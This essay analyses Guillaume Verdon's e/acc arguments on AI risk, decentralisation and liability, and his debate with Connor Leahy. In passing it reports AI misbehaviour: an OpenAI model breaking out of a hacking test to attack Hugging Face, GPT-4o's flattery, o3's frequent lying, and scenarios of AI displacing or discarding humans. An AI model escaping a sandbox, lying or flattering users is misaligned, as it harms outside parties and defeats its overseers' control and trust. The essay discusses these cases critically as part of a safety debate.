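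Several readers objected that Mowshowitz had ignored the notes' claims about consciousness. Verdon and Bayeslord write there that nobody needs to worry about "zombie" intelligences, clever machines with no inner experience, because conscious ones will outcompete them. One reader passed on a friend's interpretation that e/acc assumes markets will keep AI friendly to people, since killing customers is bad for business. On this reading, e/acc doesn't want anyone dead but welcomes machines as heirs if humans die out for some other reason. Another reader asked what evidence there was that zombies would lose, and the notes contain none.

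The readers are right that Verdon cares about consciousness, but a universe full of conscious machines could still have no people in it. A better reply to Mowshowitz is Verdon's forecast, from a few weeks later, that humans will most likely augment themselves with AI. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he expected them to coexist with AI that has no biological anchor, and he appealed to a responsibility to the additional future humans a bigger civilisation could support. Someone who expected his own programme to kill everyone would be unlikely to argue that way. Yudkowsky therefore seems to have been wrong on the question of fact, because he expects superintelligence to kill people, while Verdon expects most of them to merge with it. Still, the most likely of several futures can have a probability well under 50%, and Verdon didn't say what he thought of the others.

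Yudkowsky had a point about value. Hsu asked Verdon on Manifold about people for whom nothing could make up for the loss of humanity. Verdon said he understood, since evolution makes everyone want their own genes and ideas to persist, but he urged people to take a more impartial view. He expects some humans to change their genes, some to merge with machines, and some machines to develop independently, and said he was "at peace with all these paths". He thinks people who never change will slowly die out.

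Fridman asked whether AI would *kill* all or most humans. The answer could be no even if people dwindled over several centuries while their machines flourished, or copied their minds into computers and gave up their bodies. Yudkowsky might still call the first outcome doom, but both could be successes by the standard of the notes. A p(doom) from Verdon would therefore be hard to compare with other people's unless he also explained which of these outcomes it covered.

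### Fear that fulfils itself

Verdon also thinks that worrying about doom is dangerous. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2023 that the doom mindset is "hyperstitious" and that "if you believe it, you're increasing the likelihood of it happening". A hyperstition is a belief that helps to bring about what it describes. For example, a sound bank can fail when enough depositors expect it to and withdraw their money. Verdon thought this kind of pessimism about technology was spreading online by early 2022, and he meant e/acc to spread optimism just as readily.

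It is obvious how fear of a bank failure can cause one. Verdon gave few details in 2023 of how fear of AI could do the same, but by July 2026 he had offered several. He told Manifold that brains steer the world towards what they predict, an idea he takes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, and compared this to a car drifting towards whatever the driver is looking at. He said that people obsessed with deadly viruses study designs close to the deadliest ones, and then something leaks from a laboratory, and that heads of AI companies heard doomers describe an enormously powerful machine and decided it was worth building. The war he fears between people and machines would also be self-fulfilling, because human threats would provoke it.

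The virus example is the most convincing, since research meant to prevent a disaster can cause one. But the danger comes from making the virus. Someone who puts p(doom) at 20% and campaigns against such research isn't adding to that danger, so the example doesn't support Verdon's broader advice to stop thinking about doom. The story about AI companies has a different problem. Verdon wants powerful AI to arrive quickly, and if doomers accidentally sped it up, they brought doom closer only if that AI is dangerous, which is what they have been saying.

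A separate claim is that language models might learn to act like the hostile AI described in their training data. These models learn by predicting text, and much of the text about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes it turning on its makers. Verdon didn't make this argument in either interview, and it needs different evidence from a claim about people's fears. Researchers would have to train models on data that differ only in how much they contain about hostile AI, then compare how the models behave. If more of this text led to worse behavior, companies would have good reason to filter it or add stories about well-behaved machines. That result wouldn't show that frightened people bring about catastrophe, and companies could change their training data even if people kept worrying about AI.

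Warnings can also prevent what they describe. Programmers spent years fixing date errors before January 2000 because people had warned that computers would fail. Lex Fridman made a similar point when he interviewed Verdon on his podcast, saying that he works much better when he dreads missing a deadline, and that "we're all going to die" might be a powerful way to motivate people to make AI safe. Verdon replied that "anxiety is good", and later in the interview he said he would support work on AI safety if nobody were doing it. He had already praised the satellites that warn us of solar flares. Unlike solar flares, AI companies respond to what people believe about them, and a company can react to a warning by racing ahead or by fixing the fault.

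Verdon himself uses warnings to try to prevent outcomes he fears. When Hsu asked him on Manifold to describe the nightmare in which the doomers win, he said, "I almost don't want to think about it," and that he didn't want to give them ideas. He then described a world government with a single all-powerful AI that manufactures consent and keeps democracy as an illusion. Later he called his warnings about where centralised AI is heading "a wake-up call". If such warnings can help people avoid an AI dictatorship, warnings about extinction might also help prevent it.

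## The dangers he ranks higher, and the debate with Connor Leahy

Verdon thinks an AI-enabled dictatorship is more likely than a massacre by AI because history is full of dictators. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that there is a "data-driven prior" for what people do with too much power, and that doomers get theirs from films like *The Terminator*. In the future he fears most, only the government and a few companies have AI, and they control information so thoroughly that they could persuade the public AI had never existed.

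### History and science fiction

History is good evidence that concentrated power is dangerous, but weak evidence that it is more dangerous than AI itself. Until someone builds a superintelligence, there will be no record of one massacring people, whether the risk is 0.01% or 50%, just as there was no record of deaths from nuclear weapons in 1940. It also matters little whether people first met an idea in fiction, since H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel three decades before Hiroshima.

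Fridman asked whether AI could itself become the dictator. People might let it allocate resources because it does this better than they do, and it might later decide they are dispensable. If powerful rulers tend to mistreat the weak, that is some reason to worry about powerful machines too.

Verdon replied that centralised control has never been the best way to run anything. A company whose 10,000 employees all reported directly to the chief executive would struggle, he said, even if the chief executive were an AI, because no single mind could take in and act on so much information. Successful organisations have layers, each dealing with its own small area. He expects AI to break up in the same way, into smaller systems that communicate.

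He may be right about efficiency, but inefficient dictatorships have lasted for decades. They have layers too, and the dictator needs the people in them to obey more than he needs to read every report. Verdon's reply also weakens his own warning, because if centralised control works too badly for an AI to rule the world, a few people using AI should struggle to rule it too.

### Keeping AI in many hands

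Verdon's remedies follow a principle from quantum computing. Engineers protect information by spreading it over many quantum bits, so a fault in one doesn't destroy it. He wants to spread control of AI in the same way, so nobody can capture the whole system by corrupting a few people. His example was OpenAI, where a few board members had nearly broken up the company weeks before the interview.

He therefore wants competition between companies, "separation of AI and state", and open models, which anyone can download and run, to be nearly as good as the best private ones. He also worries that AI hardware depends on Nvidia's chip designs, TSMC's factories in Taiwan and ASML's chipmaking machines. More variety in hardware would reduce that dependence and also benefit Extropic, which hopes to sell an alternative.

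Verdon said more about this in an X Space on February 4, 2024. The automatic transcript, AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024), doesn't label the speakers, but one of them is clearly Verdon because he tells the story of founding e/acc. He argues that governments and big companies will use AI to steer people, who will need their own AI to resist. He opposes making people register their AI chips like guns, and he opposes government backdoors in the hardware.

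These remedies work only if nobody gets too far ahead. Fridman asked what would happen if one company made a great leap and kept the method secret. Verdon doubts that such a "fast takeoff" will happen. He expects "one big exponential" and no "hyperbolic singularity". In exponential growth every doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth the doublings get shorter. If the first takes a year, the next six months and the next three, the total time is

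1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2 years,

so the curve reaches infinity in two years. Nothing real would get that far, but a company that followed this path even briefly could leave everyone else behind.

Ordinary exponential growth can do the same if it is fast enough. Suppose open models trail the best private ones by six months. If capability on some measure doubles every six months, the best private models are twice as capable, but if it doubles every month, they are 64 times as capable (2⁶). Faster progress therefore upsets the balance Verdon wants, unless open models also catch up sooner.

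Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who accused Jezos of welcoming human extinction, fears the hyperbolic pattern. In *Pick Your Poison*, an August 2026 episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, he describes each model training its successor, with the cycle shrinking from a month to a week.

Events that summer had given Verdon's fear of the state some support. On June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials thus showed they could cut off access to some of the world's best AI by pressuring a single company. But the models returned on July 1, and no one had set up a lasting monopoly. The episode also isn't evidence about the probability of an AI massacre, so it can't confirm Verdon's ranking.

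It does show a drawback of open models. Anthropic could withdraw Fable and Mythos because it controlled access to them, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. This protects users if the government is abusing its power, but it also leaves them at risk if the model is dangerous.

Mowshowitz describes this as a choice of poisons: either a few people control AI and make the decisions for everyone, or control is spread widely and competition pushes people to hand more and more decisions to machines until nobody is in control. He thinks people tend to reject the danger they understand best and hope the other one isn't real. That describes Verdon well, but it also describes anyone who would put a single authority in charge of AI without explaining who would keep it in check. Verdon complained in the X Space that his opponents never answer that question.

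### Breeding safe AI

Verdon also argues that AI would become safe without much regulation. He told Fridman that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. He expects that businesses would then avoid unreliable models, so the money would go to reliable ones. In the X Space he said that a harmful AI would get no customers and no chips to run on, and would in that sense die. He compared this to breeding dogs from wolves, which produced animals that are safer and easier to read.

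Verdon agrees with his opponents here more than his rhetoric suggests. Fridman read him four proposals from a 2023 paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers: access to AI laboratories for independent auditors, a third of AI research money for safety, mandatory safety measures for models with dangerous capabilities, and liability for foreseeable harm. Verdon called the fixed share arbitrary and said auditing firms would appear anyway because customers would want proof of reliability. He had already endorsed liability. Mowshowitz also favours it, and prefers strict liability to laws about how companies train their models.

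Liability is weakest against the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth and no one would be left to sue after an extinction. If a company worth $10 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million. The gamble is profitable for the company if it brings in an extra $500 million.

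Customers also care more about harm to themselves than about harm to others. Drivers bought leaded petrol for decades because it stopped their engines knocking, while the lead damaged children's brains, and governments had to ban it. Dog breeders didn't always want gentle animals either, and some bred dogs to fight.

Fridman asked Verdon about an argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who agrees that AI development is an evolutionary process but thinks natural selection may favour AIs over humans and lead to human extinction. Verdon answered that people set the selection pressure, since they run the models they find useful. He thinks humans working with AI are a powerful combination and said it wasn't clear that AI alone would displace them.

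Whether selection by customers would prevent the outcome Hendrycks fears depends on how long humans keep adding something. In chess, a strong player helped by a computer could for some years beat a computer playing alone, but today's programs gain almost nothing from human help. If business goes the same way, a company that removes slow human managers will undercut one that keeps them, and customers will reward it, even if every AI involved does exactly what its buyer wants. Selection by customers could then favour the outcome he fears.

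Mowshowitz raises the same objection to David Dalrymple, a researcher associated with the British agency ARIA's programme on safe AI. According to Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple's p(doom) had fallen from around 70% to under 5%, partly because he expected market feedback to push companies towards training methods that make models good. This is close to Verdon's argument. Mowshowitz objects that even if AI had a 95% chance of doing what people mean, p(doom) would be at least 5% and could be higher, because obedient superintelligences competing for resources could still leave humans powerless.

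Fridman objected that customers lack perfect information and that dishonest companies manipulate them. Verdon said this was why people need freedom of speech and information. Those freedoms work well for exposing common faults. Mowshowitz thinks that if a company passes off a dishonest model as honest, users will expose it within about two days. But free speech can only spread what somebody has already found out, so it wouldn't expose a fault that first appeared during a catastrophe.

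Users may keep using a model even when they know about a fault. Mowshowitz gives two OpenAI models as examples. GPT-4o flattered people so much that some became attached to it and demanded it back after it was gone. People used o3 even though it often lied, because it was the best at reasoning. He concludes that customers want reliability but want capability more, though he thinks reliability is part of the reason Anthropic has done well.

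### Three hours with Connor Leahy

Verdon defended these views against Connor Leahy in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024). According to his biography on the Modern CTO Podcast, Leahy co-founded the AI research group EleutherAI and ran the safety company Conjecture until 2026. The debate lasts about three hours, and the chapter on AI itself begins only after the first hour. Leahy spent much of the time testing Verdon's principles on hypothetical cases.

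One listener took notes for the LessWrong post *my thoughts on the beff jezos connor leahy debate*. The listener, somewhat closer to e/acc than to its critics, found Leahy's conduct embarrassing. A commenter who had also watched the whole debate thought Leahy was right about everything and Verdon was evasive.

Leahy began by asking whether any technology should be banned. After a long detour, Verdon agreed that perhaps some should. Leahy then asked what people should do about a device that could collapse the "false vacuum", and whether they should hide it. Some physicists have speculated that the universe is not in its lowest-energy state, and that if something tipped it into a lower one, the change would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Verdon asked in return what would happen if there were dangerous aliens. Such aliens would be a reason to want powerful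 technology, but not to build a device that destroys its owners.

The argument then turned to whether growth is the only thing that matters. Leahy said he valued puppies, happiness and friendship. By the listener's account, Verdon asked why he valued friendship and answered that evolution had built it into people. Leahy accused him of confusing "is" with "ought", or treating a fact about the world as if it settled what people should value. The listener thought the accusation was unfair, and it would be if Verdon was only explaining where friendship comes from. But if he meant that friendship matters only because it once helped people survive and multiply, Leahy was right, since evolution also gave people a taste for sugar and that doesn't mean they should eat more of it.

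Later, Verdon said that e/acc was about maximising free energy, and Leahy asked whether its supporters should then want to collapse the false vacuum. The listener called this bad faith, since almost any value looks absurd when taken to its limit. A commenter agreed that Leahy had debated badly but defended the question. The commenter argued that Verdon claims to get his values from physics, and the equations he cites contain no exceptions for unreasonable cases, so any exceptions he adds must come from somewhere other than physics.

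According to Mowshowitz, who published long notes on the debate, Verdon briefly admitted that growth and free energy were not the only things he valued for their own sake. Mowshowitz complained that Verdon kept switching between reasonable claims and much stronger ones. He thought he could work with the Verdon who made the reasonable claims. Mowshowitz is an opponent, but the LessWrong notes contain an example of this switching, since Verdon opposed slowing down on principle yet accepted that some technologies might need banning.

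On open models, Leahy asked whether anyone should publish the designs for the F-16 fighter jet, and then whether people should release an AI that could design one. He later explained that he asks such questions to find out whether someone would release even a dangerous AI, because discussing whether AI is dangerous is only useful with someone who wouldn't. Verdon argued in the X Space the next day that people need open models for protection against tyranny. But publishing the F-16 designs would not serve that purpose well, because hostile governments could build the jet and few private citizens could.

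Near the end of the debate, Leahy gave his main argument for worrying about AI. He said he couldn't name the date or the technology that would cause a catastrophe, but that people who keep rolling dice without removing the bad faces will "eventually" roll death. He also said that the world is not ergodic, which means that the average over many possible outcomes can be very different from what happens to one player over time. If each round of a game has a 90% chance of tripling your wealth and a 10% chance of ending the game with nothing, your expected wealth is multiplied by 2.7 each round, but the chance that you have anything left after 50 rounds is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A civilisation that always maximised expected growth could be ruined in the same way.

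The conclusion depends on the risk staying high. If people halved the risk after every roll, starting from 1%, the total would never reach 2%. The listener objected that Leahy had assumed people would keep advancing technology forever without slowing down, whatever happened. One commenter added that no invention has wiped people out since the industrial revolution began, so anyone who expects one to should have to prove it. That record is limited evidence of safety, because people can only look back on a history they survived. Leahy's own example was the Cold War, when, he said, a single person had twice prevented a nuclear launch.

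The two men were closer on regulation than they sounded. When Leahy said people needed to make policy and improve institutions, Verdon replied that they should do all that, but that it was "far too early". In the X Space, he said he wanted some control from above, but only a "super light touch". Leahy asked when the right time would be. Verdon would say only that it wasn't now, and Leahy shouted that Verdon had no plan.

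### "Too early" as an estimate

If a technology has no benefits, someone can support banning it without estimating its risk. Nobody needs to know the odds that a universe-destroying device will go off to see that it shouldn't exist. Verdon treats research on new viruses in much the same way. He said in the X Space that a free market wouldn't look for them because they have little upside. But he thinks the upside of AI is enormous, so he has to judge whether the danger is large enough to justify giving some of it up.

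"Far too early" is a judgment of this kind, because it implies that the danger is small for now and that people will still have time to act when it grows. One commenter compared the problem to a comet with a 10% chance of hitting the Earth in a hundred years. The right time to start work depends on both when the comet arrives and how long the defence takes to build. If good AI regulation takes five years and dangerous AI might arrive in three, it is already late to start.

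The listener agreed with Verdon about the timing but said people would probably need to slow down if an AI told to collect diamonds in the game Minecraft instead hacked the computer it was running on. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a test of its hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Cognitive Revolution recounts. This is less surprising than the Minecraft case would be, since the test was about hacking and the developers had carelessly left a route to the internet. Mowshowitz still thinks the important failure was that the AI tried at all. In the debate, Verdon didn't name any event that would make regulation timely, so his "too early" rests on an estimate of near-term risk that he hasn't stated.
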